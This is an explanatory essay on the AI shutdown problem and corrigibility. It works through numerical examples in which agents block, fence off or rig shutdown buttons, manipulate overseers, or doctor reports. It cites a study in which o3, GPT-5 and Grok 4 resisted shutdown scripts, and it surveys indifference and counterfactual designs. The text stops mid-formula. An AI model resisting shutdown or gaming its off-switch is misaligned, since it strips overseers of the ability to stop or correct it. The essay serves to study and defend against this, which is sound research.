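# Whether an advanced agent would protect its undo button or shutdown switch, and how that protection could stop people from acting

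## The button, the agent and what it means to protect

In AI safety research, the shutdown problem is how to build an agent (a system that makes plans and carries them out) that stops when people tell it to, does not interfere with their telling it, and otherwise does its job well. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its standard form in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, change it or shut it down. The shutdown button is their simplest case of correction, simple enough to analyze mathematically. The button can be any signal people use to tell the agent to stop. An undo button also tells the agent to reverse what it has done, or lets people reverse it themselves.

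One family of proposals makes the agent plan as if nobody will press the button. These proposals are attractive because such an agent gains nothing by fighting over the button. It is much less clear what else the agent would do with it. The agent might maintain the button, neglect it, or shut it behind the same barriers that keep out intruders.

### Expected utility and the factory

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. An agent seldom knows for certain which outcome an action will bring, so it takes each outcome's number, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

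EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome; action) × U(outcome)

An expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that real AI systems have no utility function that programmers can simply read or edit. It compares the model to the physics exercise in which a perfect sphere rolls down a perfectly smooth slope, since anyone who can't solve that exercise will have more trouble with a real hill.

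Suppose an agent runs a factory, and its utility function counts only output. A full run has a utility of 100. Partway through, people check the agent's work. With probability 0.6 they are content and leave it alone. With probability 0.4 they are alarmed and press the shutdown button, which cuts the output to 0. Before anyone looks, the agent can give up 2 units of utility to block the button, say by cutting a wire.

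- Leave the button alone: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60
- Block it: 100 − 2 = 98

So the agent blocks the button. It gives up 2 to do this, and would give up as much as 40. It would still give up 2 if the chance of alarm were only 3%. The block doesn't have to be reliable either. Giving up 2 is worthwhile for any measure that lowers the chance of a press by more than two percentage points.

The agent in this sum places no value on staying switched on for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that the usual worry concerns self-preservation as a means to other ends, not as an end in itself. The argument therefore applies to many goals. The result is the same if factory output is replaced with titanium cubes or discovered facts, because a stopped agent produces neither. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch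 the coffee if you're dead." Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early general statement of the idea, describing "drives" that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them.

Simple systems escape the problem because they can't act on the incentive. As Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem*, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero does not represent the possibility of being turned off and has no means of preventing it. A capable agent with tools might disable the switch, copy itself to other servers, make threats, or block access to its power source. Thornley also shows that the result does not depend on strict expected utility maximisation. He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Under six fairly mild conditions on its preferences, an agent that would rather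 have the button stay unpressed reliably chooses to prevent a press. A further theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more weight it gives to later results, the more it will give up early on to control the button later. This is a problem because people want patient agents for long jobs.

The incentive can also run the other way. Suppose the designers try to make shutdown palatable by awarding the factory agent 150 for stopping when someone presses. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 = 120, and spending 2 to frighten people into a certain press is worth 148. Soares and colleagues prove both halves of this: too small a reward for shutdown gives the agent reason to prevent a press, and too large a reward gives it reason to cause one, if necessary by doing deliberate harm until people reach for the button. (Their indifference formula tries to set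 the reward so that neither pays.)

A fixed fine for blocking deters the agent only up to a certain size of reward. A fine of 50 lowers the value of blocking to 48, below the 60 for leaving the button alone, so the agent leaves it alone. But if the value of the output doubles, leaving the button alone is worth 120 and blocking is worth 200 − 2 − 50 = 148, so the agent blocks. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of shutdown research and law, Benavoli and colleagues proved more generally that no ordinary utility scale can express an absolute ban on ignoring an order to stop, since no finite penalty outweighs every reward the task might offer. The designer has to rank the stop command ahead of every other objective. Soares and colleagues raise a different objection to finite fines, which I find harder to get around even in principle. A fine covers only what the designers define as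 "blocking", so the agent still has a reason to search for methods the definition misses.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the claim that "almost any goal" leads here needs further assumptions. An agent may have many goals at once, including respect for people's wishes, and staying on can serve one goal without serving the whole set. The factory example supports this. If the agent counts overriding alarmed people as a loss, blocking is worth 98 minus 0.4 times that loss, and the agent leaves the button alone once the loss exceeds 95. But this safety depends on the designers having given the agent the right goals with the right weights, and people want a button mainly in case the designers haven't done so.

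Formal results leave a similar gap. Turner and colleagues proved that policies which maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because an agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that it takes a separate argument to conclude that an agent would disempower humanity.

Tests on real models give the default argument limited support. In a study that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models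 that they should comply by continuing to request the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. Unclear instructions seem to explain much of the behaviour. The factory agent differs because it fully understands what the button does.

### Three meanings of "protect"

Protecting a button can mean keeping anyone from pressing it. The factory agent does this when it cuts the wire. It would also be doing this if it doctored its reports so that nobody became alarmed, even though the button would still work and be within easy reach.

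Protecting the button can also mean keeping it in working order, for example by replacing a corroded contact, testing the line or stopping a vandal from smashing it. People who hope that an agent will protect its off switch have this meaning in mind.

Protecting the button can also mean keeping everyone away from it, with a locked door or a fence. A fence that keeps out vandals also keeps out a manager who has good reason to press the button. The agent may have built the fence to stop saboteurs, without intending to prevent anyone from pressing the button.

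A steel cover can protect a button from rain or stop people from pressing it, so looking at the cover won't show which kind of protection it provides. Testing the button won't show this either, because a button can pass every electrical test while it sits behind a door that nobody can open.

### What a button needs in order to be useful

Thornley's condition is that the button be "always operational and within our control", and that the agent always shut down when someone presses it. That secures a shutdown whenever people call for one. For the shutdown to do them any good, rather more has to be true:

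- The button exists. An agent that moves its work to a new machine without a button has left the old one connected to nothing that matters.
- It works, from the contact under the finger to the code that stops the agent.
- People can reach it in time.
- They know when to press it. This takes honest information about what the agent is doing, and enough understanding to be alarmed by the right things.
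- Pressing it still helps. If the factory has already emptied its tanks into the river, stopping the production line comes too late.

An agent can make the button useless by spoiling any one of these, and it can do so without touching the button.

Pressing the button can also cause harm. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is halfway through constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If it immediately drops control of its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. *The Law of Stop* makes the related point that a strict stop command works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the move to a safe state.

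An undo button needs everything on that list, plus a record of how things stood before, agent actions that can be reversed, enough time, materials and energy to reverse them, and someone or something to do the reversing. In the building example, taking the structure down again could require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days, so an undo command may prolong the activity of the system that people wanted to stop. Undo buttons can also become less effective over time in a way that shutdown buttons don't. Once customers have used the factory's goods, pressing the button can't bring those goods back, though it can still halt the next batch.

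For AI systems in 2026, "kill switch" is a loose name for many possible interventions. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from disconnecting a single chip to disconnecting a whole data center. One working example is OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system that halts the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to stop them.

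### What the 2015 paper asks of a corrigible agent

Soares and colleagues set out four demands:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any successor agent it builds must be corrigible too.

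The demand for repair requires the agent to keep the button working. The demand to preserve people's ability to correct the agent is broader. On a natural reading, it also rules out a fence around the button, since people who can't reach the button can't use it to correct the agent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a concrete version of the same demand, in which an agent that can edit its own code should leave the part that obeys the button intact and fit the same button to every robot it makes.

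When Soares and colleagues turn to the mathematics, the list changes. They assume two utility functions, a normal goal for the agent to follow before a press and a shutdown goal for it to follow afterwards, and they look for a way to combine the two into one. The combined function should:

1. give the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button;
2. give it no reason to prevent a press;
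3. give it no reason to cause a press;
4. give it reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise have it pursue the normal goal.

Read literally, these five demands no longer include repair, so an agent could meet all of them and still let the button corrode. Later work has mostly kept to this narrower problem. Thornley notes that, unlike corrigibility, his notion of shutdownability does not require an agent to repair the button. Thorstad also sets aside repair and preservation. He drops the ban on causing the button to be pressed as well, reasoning that an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

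Once repair is included again, the question is how much effort the agent should put into it. Soares and colleagues see a tension between preserving shutdown behaviour and pursuing the normal goal while the button is unpressed, because upkeep takes time and effort that could go towards that goal. They also reject telling the agent to preserve shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because it might then use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. A factory agent that uses 1% of its resources to replace an electrical contact in the button seems sensible. One that uses 90% on hourly inspections would have little left for running the factory.

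### Conditioning and intervening

Planning "as if nobody will press the button" can mean two different things, which can be illustrated with a barometer. Suppose a storm follows 30 mornings in every 100. The barometer's needle is low on 24 of those 30 mornings, and on 7 of the 70 that stay fine. Someone who sees a low needle should put the chance of a storm at 24 in 31, or about 77%. If they instead push the needle down with a finger, the chance of a storm is still 30%.

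The first calculation, conditioning, is usually written P(storm | needle low). It keeps only the cases in which the needle is low, along with everything a low needle is evidence for, such as falling air pressure. The second, intervening, is usually written P(storm | do(needle low)). It treats the needle's position as set from outside, so the position is no longer evidence of anything that came before it.

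In the factory, the button corresponds to the needle and people's alarm to the weather. People press the button only when they are alarmed, and alarmed people always press it if they can. An agent that leaves the button alone and conditions on its staying unpressed therefore rules out every case in which people are alarmed, and plans as if they are certain to be content. An agent that intervenes keeps the original odds. It plans as if people are alarmed with probability 0.4 but never press the button, and it doesn't need to explain why they don't.

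## Agents that judge plans by the cases where the button stays unpressed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-authored *Corrigibility*, described an imaginary device loosely related to these designs in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The device, called the Outcome Pump, contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its user specifies heads and then flips a coin, the pump resets every future in which the coin lands tails, so the user sees heads. The user can also grade outcomes by giving each one its own chance of a reset. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails has a 1% chance, a fair coin will favour tails by 99 to 1.

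In the story, the user's mother is inside a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The user sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, far enough from the centre to make a reset unlikely. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it makes a reset almost certain, so the pump should almost never do anything that upsets the user enough to press it. As the user starts to reach for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them before they can press it.

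Some invented numbers show why the Regret Button fails. Suppose events could go in 1,000 equally likely ways. The user ends up content in 10 of them, presses the button in 970, and wants to press it but can't in 20. The pump resets the 970, which leaves 30 futures, and in 20 of those the user can't press the button. The share of futures with a helpless user rises from 2% to 67% because the pump detects regret only through the button. Yudkowsky was writing about how much of human morality a safe wish would have to contain, and in 2024 he added a note saying that the example isn't literally about AI. Still, an agent with an enormous penalty for button presses would have an incentive to disable the user, since that avoids the penalty as surely as pleasing them does.

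An agent that judges plans by their unpressed cases can't reset anything, so presses still happen. It scores a plan by how good those cases are on average, so having more of them doesn't in itself raise the score. Dropping a beam on the user, for example, would turn the 970 pressed cases into unpressed ones. An agent that penalises presses would count this as a huge improvement. The agent that judges by unpressed cases gains only if the 970 extra cases are better, by its normal goal, than the 30 it was already counting. That depends on when people press, which is the weak point of the design.

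### Indifference to a detonator

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) made the first formal proposal of this kind. In its example, an observer holds a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An ordinary AI that planned to defect would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the observer. Armstrong expects that a very intelligent AI would find this only slightly harder than defecting if there were no explosives. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to take this extra step. A plan without it would be simpler and more likely to work, and would leave the explosives under human control.

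Setting the two values equal by hand would require knowing how much the AI values defection. Anyone who knew that, Armstrong observes, would simply set the value to zero or to minus infinity. His proposal gets round this by adjusting the utilities automatically. It takes a chance event X with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement, and connects it to the explosives so that X = 1 sets them off with very high probability. If the AI's original utility function is u, its new one, v, is:

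v = u, if X = 0

v = u − (average of u when X = 1) + (average of u when X = 0), if X = 1

Armstrong takes both averages over worlds that share the same history up to the moment of the event. Suppose that at some point the AI expects a utility of 100 if X = 0 and 0 if X = 1. The correction adds 100 to the worlds where X = 1, which doesn't require anyone to understand u. Both outcomes now have an average utility of 100, so the AI makes the same decisions beforehand whether the chance of X = 1 is 1% or 99%.

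The AI knows that the explosives are there and will probably work, but it plans as if they will fail. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains this with a coin. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that knows the coin is fair but receives a fixed reward whenever it lands heads will do the same, because its bet affects its reward only if the coin lands tails. The two agents behave identically, although only the first has a false belief.

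Armstrong allowed X to be any chance event, even the future value of the stock market, but he preferred a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant whatever the AI does or learns. It also keeps the calculation from breaking down. If the AI worked out in advance that X = 0 was impossible, the correction would need the average utility of worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero.

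### Compensation for a press

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adapted the idea to agents that acquire their values over time. Soares and colleagues used a variation of it for the shutdown button. Their agent is indifferent to the press itself, with no quantum measurement in between.

Their model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a. It then makes a single observation, which includes whether anyone has pressed the button. Finally it takes a second action. Its utility function combines the normal goal, U_N, with the shutdown goal, U_S:

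U = U_N, if nobody presses

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody presses

The extra term f(a) is a payment that depends on the first action:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here E[U_N | no press; a] is the agent's average score on the normal goal over the cases where it does a and nobody presses the button. The compensation term adds this average and subtracts the score the agent expects on the shutdown goal.

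To see what the agent ends up maximising, write N for the first average in that formula, S for the second, and q for the probability of a press after action a. Then:

E[U; a] = (1 − q) × N + q × (S + f(a))

= (1 − q) × N + q × (S + N − S)

= (1 − q) × N + q × N

= N

The agent's choice of first action no longer depends on q or S. It chooses this action exactly as if it were pursuing the normal goal and conditioning on nobody pressing the button. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) similarly describes such an agent as effectively assuming that a shutdown instruction cannot occur.

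In the factory from the previous section, leaving the button alone gave N = 100 and S = 0, so the compensation for a press is 100. The expected utility is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0 + 100) = 100. Giving up 2 to cut the wire lowers both N and the expected utility to 98. Giving up 2 to frighten people into pressing also lowers the expected utility to 98. This agent therefore prefers leaving the button alone by 100 to 98, whereas the agent without compensation preferred blocking it by 98 to 60.

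Fixed compensation wouldn't keep the agent indifferent to the button being pressed for long. If the agent won a lottery, it would have more to lose from a press than the compensation covered, and after a large loss it might welcome a press. So the compensation has to change with the agent's prospects, and a longer version of the model needs a separate amount for every partial history the agent might go through.

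The definition of f(a) looks circular at first. The second action depends on U, U depends on f, and f depends on how well the second action turns out. But f depends only on the first action, which is over by the time anyone presses. From then on it adds the same amount to every option, so the agent picks whichever second action the shutdown goal ranks highest. The designers can work out that choice first and calculate f afterwards. It follows that the agent does try to shut down once somebody presses. (The subtraction of S has a side effect, which is that the agent won't pay anything to make its successor agents obey the button.)

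### When blocking gains nothing

Suppose people in the factory press the button at random 40% of the time, regardless of how the work is going. The pressed cases are then a fair sample of all the cases, so leaving them out doesn't change the average utility. Blocking every press would put those cases back, again without changing the average. The agent therefore won't give up even a tiny amount of utility to block the button or to cause a press.

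This removes only one motive for interfering with people. If cutting the wire saved electricity worth 1 unit, the agent would cut it, because it would get 101 units instead of 100. Carey and Everitt give a small example that uses manipulation instead of wire-cutting. A human is equally likely to want the AI to shut down or to carry on. Without manipulation, the human asks for shutdown exactly when they want it, but after manipulation they may fail to ask. If manipulation happens to serve the AI's normal goal, the compensated agent manipulates the human and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The human's expected utility is then −1/4, compared with 0 if the AI had shut down.

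Carey and Everitt prove that indifference produces an agent people can stop, but they have to assume most of what a designer would want to establish. Among other things, they assume that the agent's best plans, judged by the cases where the button stays unpressed, leave people ready to ask for shutdown whenever they would expect to benefit from it. They also assume that those plans leave the agent able to obey.

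### A machine that breaks half the time

The factory now has a machine with an equal chance of working or breaking. The factory's output is worth 100 if the machine works and 20 if it breaks. In either case, people press the button with probability 0.4, which reduces the output's value to 0. The agent makes its arrangements before anyone knows whether the machine will work.

If the agent leaves the button alone, the machine works and nobody presses the button in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases. The machine breaks and nobody presses the button in another 30%. The average over these unpressed cases is 60.

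Next, suppose the agent blocks presses only when the machine works. The unpressed cases now include all 50% in which the machine works, but still only 30% in which it breaks:

(0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 20) / 0.8 = 56 / 0.8 = 70

The agent would give up almost 10 units for this selective shield but nothing to block every press. A complete block brings back the good and bad cases in equal numbers, so the average returns to 60.

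The agent can do better still by wiring the button to press itself whenever the machine breaks. Then the button stays unpressed only when the machine works, and those cases average 100. If the wiring lowers the value by 2, the plan is worth 98, and the agent would accept any reduction below 40.

| Plan, before costs | Chance of no press | Value to the agent | Actual average output |
|---|---|---|---|
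| Leave the button alone | 60% | 60 | 36 |
| Block every press | 100% | 60 | 60 |
| Block presses only when the machine works | 80% | 70 | 56 |
| Press automatically when the machine breaks | 30% | 100 | 30 |

The agent most values the plan that produces the least. The machine breaks as often as before, and the factory now also stops each time it breaks. These stops don't lower the plan's value to the agent, because f(a) makes each press worth the average of the unpressed cases, which are now all successes.

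The agent has a reason to shield the button and a reason to take control of it, because a press removes a case from the average it uses to judge plans. Removing a below-average case raises the average, so the agent gains from a press in any case worse than its current average and loses from a press in any case better than it. As the agent removes bad cases, the average rises, which puts more cases below it. With four equally likely outputs of 0, 50, 70 and 100, the average starts at 55. Removing 0 and 50 raises it to 85. Now 70 is below the average too, and removing it leaves only 100. An agent that could control the button with little enough effort would arrange a press in every case except the best.

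People don't usually press at random. Suppose they press 80% of the time when the machine works, perhaps because they dislike what the factory makes, and 10% of the time when it breaks. The unpressed cases are mostly breakdowns and average about 35 units. Blocking every press would raise the average to 60, so the agent would give up as much as 25 units for a complete block. If people instead press 80% of the time when the machine breaks and 10% when it works, the unpressed cases average about 85. Losing the button would lower the average by about 25 units, so the agent has a reason to keep the button in good repair.

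The last case is not very reassuring, because "good" and "bad" here are defined by the agent's normal goal. When that goal is wrong, people will often press the button just when the agent is doing well by its own measure. Soares and colleagues point out that if an agent expects its programmers to shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change the programmers so that they no longer react that way.

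### Coins, lottery tickets and asteroids

Soares and colleagues illustrate the failure with a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it values the toss at 5. If it first builds a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button when the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent values the toss at 10. The agent also has an incentive to remove an existing arm that presses the button after heads.

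An agent that can't reach its own button can use people instead of the arm to press it. It could commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever events go badly for its goals, so that alarmed people press the button in exactly those cases. This is much more dangerous than using the arm, because the harm happens before the shutdown.

Benja Fallenstein, another co-author of *Corrigibility*, described an extreme case of this reasoning in a 2014 post, *Utility indifference and infinite improbability drives*. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite the post as showing how such agents come to manipulate events. In the example, the agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. Because the agent considers only the cases where the button stays unpressed, it judges the plan as if the ticket were certain to win. It acts as if it could make unlikely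 things happen, like the spaceship drive in Douglas Adams's novels that gave the post its title.

A lottery ticket that costs 1 unit and has a one in ten million chance of paying 1,000,000 is ordinarily a bad buy, because its expected payout is only 0.1. But if a perfect device presses the button whenever the ticket loses, and nobody else presses it, the button stays unpressed only when the ticket wins. The agent judges the purchase by those cases alone, so it values the ticket at 999,999, minus the price of the device.

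However, the trick depends on how reliably the device presses the button. Suppose it fails to press after one losing ticket in a thousand. Out of ten million tickets, one wins and about ten thousand lose without a press. The agent then acts as if its chance of winning were about one in ten thousand, which is a thousand times the true chance but still far from certainty. The agent needs an extremely dependable button to profit from very unlikely events, so it has a reason to build one. An inspector who found the button in perfect order could easily mistake this for good behaviour.

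Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, tells the same kind of story about an asteroid, in connection with a slightly different design. This design gives fixed weights to the two goals, for example:

0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a]

The agent behaves as if the chance of a press were always 25%, so the designers hope it will have no reason to try to change that chance. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the normal goal gives 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits. If presses are independent of the asteroid, the first term is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. But the agent can take control of the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every unpressed case, and the first term rises to 0.75 × 100 = 75.

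This agent acts as if it had cut the chance of an impact from 99% to 25%, although the asteroid is still on course. Similarly, it acts as if committing to press the button after a loss could give a lottery ticket a 75% chance of winning. Under the 2015 formula, it would act as if the impact couldn't happen at all. If wiring up a button is easier than deflecting an asteroid, the agent will wire up the button instead.

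Arbital calls a button used in this way an "outcome pump", after Yudkowsky's device, which changes the future its user lives through. The planning is similar, but the agent's button changes only which futures the agent counts.

An obvious patch is to let the assumed chance of a press match the real one. The agent would look for an action that is best given some assumed chance, and that also makes the assumption true. Arbital shows that in the asteroid case there may be no such action:

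1. The agent starts by assuming a 10% chance of a press. Pressing if and only if the asteroid hits then seems to reduce the chance of impact to 10%.
2. Under that plan the real chance of a press is 99%, because the asteroid will probably hit.
3. Given an assumed chance of 99%, it looks better to press if and only if the asteroid misses, which seems to reduce the chance of impact to 1%.
4. Under that plan the real chance of a press is 1%, so the first plan looks best again.

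Thorstad makes a related complaint about a newer design, which Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested in 2026. They trained agents in simple grid worlds to collect coins as efficiently as possible for each length of time they might run, while showing no preference between lengths. Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that they will be happier if they haven't paid their taxes, whether or not they are going to jail, ignoring that paying affects the chance of jail. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A conventional agent presses it and collects more coins. The new agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. It therefore gives up a real benefit, unlike the agent with the asteroid, which pursues an imaginary one. The designers accept this loss because an agent that valued longer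 runs would have a reason to resist shutdown.

In the coin, ticket and asteroid examples, the agent arranges to receive good news without improving the situation the news is about. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by assuming the agent takes it and counting everything that the action is evidence for, even if the action does not cause it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

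Fallenstein (2014), in *Exploiting EDT*, shows how someone could make money from such an agent. The agent trades on the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, an expected loss of $600,000. A researcher who can find out the truth and predict the agent's behaviour asks it for money, having arranged things so that a refusal would be evidence of a scandal. Paying doesn't prevent a scandal, but the agent pays because a scandal is less likely given that it pays. A reader commented under the post that an agent that knew of the scheme in advance would block the researcher's calls and send the emails to spam.

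Soares and colleagues calculate the consequences of the compensated agent's actions in the ordinary way, so it wouldn't have to pay the researcher. Its mistake is instead to condition on the button staying unpressed, a later event that its own actions can make depend on good luck.

### Conditioning on an event the agent can't influence

Armstrong's 2010 proposal avoids the improbability drive because it conditions on a random event rather than on the button press. In Fallenstein's account, the shutdown signal travels along a wire and has a tiny fixed chance of being interrupted. The agent expects people to press the button as often as they really will, but plans as if the signal will fail to get through each time.

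Armstrong's correction and the 2015 formula treat the breaking machine differently. Armstrong's correction compares worlds with the same history up to the random event. If the machine has already broken by then, a successful signal means the agent receives 20, the amount it would have expected with a broken machine. If the machine works, the agent receives 100. With equal weight on each case, the average is 60, and wiring the button to press itself after breakdowns doesn't change it. The 2015 formula pools the two situations because in its three-step model the agent learns about the press and the machine in the same observation, so a single amount has to cover both.

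This protection lasts only while the agent can't influence the interruption. Fallenstein shows that the drive comes back once the agent can. For example, an agent with a lottery ticket makes sure that somebody presses the button, then arranges for the signal to get through unless the ticket wins. The agent plans only for cases in which the signal fails, and in all of those it has won the lottery.

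Even if the agent can't tamper with the random event, it will make terrible bets. Suppose it has assets of 10 and a businessperson has 100. The agent promises to have its button pressed and offers a bet on the signal. If the signal gets through, the businessperson takes the 10, and if it fails, the agent takes the 100. In Fallenstein's example the chance of failure is one in 10^100, so anyone would accept. The agent wants the bet too, because it plans as if the signal will certainly fail, and it almost certainly loses everything it has. Soares and colleagues mention such gambles as a remaining drawback of Armstrong's version.

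Armstrong and O'Rourke state the condition for this kind of planning to work. They call an event unriggable if nothing the agent does can change its expected probability. Let Z be the event the agent is supposed to disregard, and give the agent a constant reward c whenever Z happens. The value of a plan is then:

P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × E[R | not Z]

where R is the agent's usual reward. If P(Z) is the same for every plan, the ranking of plans depends only on the last factor, and the agent behaves exactly as if Z were impossible. If a plan can change P(Z), the agent may prefer it for that reason alone, and the equivalence breaks down.

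The running example is a robot at a concert venue. It gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the customers are adults, and a customer's apparent age is right two times in three. Staff check 1% of customers, correct any mistake and deduct 1 point from the robot for it. The robot also loses a point whenever it asks for identification itself, and earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Judging customers honestly would earn it about 0.5 points per customer. But whether a customer has a wristband is a riggable event, and the robot gives everybody one because that earns 0.99 points per customer.

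Armstrong and O'Rourke repair the robot by making it act as if staff will check every customer. Staff would then remove any wristband it gave to an underage customer, so the wristband would lead to no drink sales but still bring a fine. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to customers it believes are old enough. The repair works because staff choose whom to check at random and the robot cannot influence their choice.

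A shutdown button is different because people are supposed to press it in response to what the agent does. A press that the agent's behaviour couldn't influence would be unriggable but useless for correction. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might remove the agent's incentive to manage the news, and later designs apply this idea by replacing the condition "no press" with the intervention do(no press).

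## Agents that assume nothing can cause a press

Two AI researchers, Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, made this replacement. Olah had the idea and Taylor helped to formalise it. Their agent scores each plan twice. It first supposes that the button stays up no matter what anyone does, and works out how well the plan would serve the normal goal. It then supposes that the button goes down no matter what anyone does, and works out how well the plan would serve the shutdown goal. Carey (2018), in *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*, gives a simple version with a fixed weight w on the second score:

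V(plan) = (1 − w) × E[U_N | do(no press); plan] + w × E[U_S | do(press); plan]

The designers choose one number, w, between 0 and 1, and use it for every plan. The formula doesn't include the real chance of a press, so the agent can't improve a plan's score by changing that chance.

This is the fixed-weight formula from the asteroid example with interventions in place of conditions. In that example, the agent raised the first term from 0.75 to 75 by committing to press the button if the asteroid hit. Under do(no press), the agent supposes that the button stays up even if the asteroid hits and a machine pushes on it. The asteroid still has a 99% chance of hitting, so the first term stays at 0.75, and the agent would do better to work on deflecting it.

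In the original factory, the first term is 100 for leaving the button alone and 98 for cutting the wire, so the agent leaves it alone. The compensated agent made the same comparison, but the two designs differ in the case of the machine that breaks half the time. There, the compensated agent valued wiring the button to press itself after breakdowns at 98, against 60 for leaving it alone. With do(no press), the breakdowns stay in the average however the button is wired, so all four plans are worth 60 before costs, and the cost of the wiring lowers that plan to 58.

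The second term gives the agent a reason, which the compensated agent lacked, to make its successors obey the button. Suppose an agent that gives the shutdown score a weight of w = 0.25 could build machines that ignore the button, raising output by 4 but lowering the shutdown score by 50. The change in its total is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 50 = −9.5, so it doesn't build them. With w = 0.01, the shutdown score counts for so little that the change is about +3.5, and the agent builds them.

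### Choosing the weights

A weight fixed by hand will usually be wrong. An agent with w = 0.25 prepares for a press a quarter of the time, even in a factory where people press the button once a decade. Olah and Taylor therefore matched the weights to the real chance of a press. A plan a* is acceptable if no other plan a gets a higher score on:

P(no press; a*) × E[U_N | do(no press); a] + P(press; a*) × E[U_S | do(press); a]

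The plan a* sets the weights, and the agent uses those weights to compare every plan, including a*. A plan works if it comes out best under the weights it sets. When the agent conditioned on the button, no plan worked in the asteroid case. There may be no single plan that works here either, but if the agent can choose at random between plans, some mixture always works. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem that game theorists also use to show that games have equilibria.

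A ten-step game illustrates such a mixture. At each step the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy it, or shut down for the remaining steps. People press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, if the button still exists. If nobody presses it, the agent's score is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, its score is the number of steps it spends shut down. The agent assumes its actions can't change the chance of a press, so it treats pressing or destroying the button as a wasted step.

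Let p be the chance of a press that the agent takes as given. Two plans matter:

- Shut down immediately. This scores 0 if nobody presses and 10 if somebody does, which averages 10p.
- Keep making paperclips and shut down only after a press. This scores 10 if nobody presses and 2 if somebody does, which averages 10 − 8p.

If p is low, the agent prefers to keep working, but then people are certain to press after the eighth paperclip, so p should have been 1. If p is high, the agent prefers to shut down immediately, but then nobody presses, so p should have been 0. The two plans tie when 10p = 10 − 8p, so p = 5/9. The agent therefore works with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down immediately, and people press with probability 5/9, which matches p.

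The agent expects to score 50/9, or about 5.6, but its real average is about 1.1. When it works, people press and it scores 2; when it shuts down immediately, nobody has a reason to press and it scores 0. Stopping after seven paperclips would have earned it 7 every time. The agent estimates the overall chance of a press correctly, but it ignores how that chance depends on which plan it follows.

### A button that occasionally fails to go down

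An intervention is a change to a causal model, a map of which events cause which. Carey notes that an advanced AI may not represent the world with such a model. Taylor found a way to get the same effect from a real event, so an ordinary expected utility maximiser can use the method.

A hidden device rolls a three-sided die with very uneven odds. Suppose that one time in a million it activates a mechanism that prevents the button from going down, and one time in a million it activates another mechanism that pushes the button down automatically. The rest of the time it does nothing, and the button moves only if someone pushes it. The agent can see the button's position but not the result of the roll. Its utility function is:

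U = q × U_N, if the first mechanism is active

U = (1 − q) × U_S, if the second mechanism is active

U = 0, if neither is active

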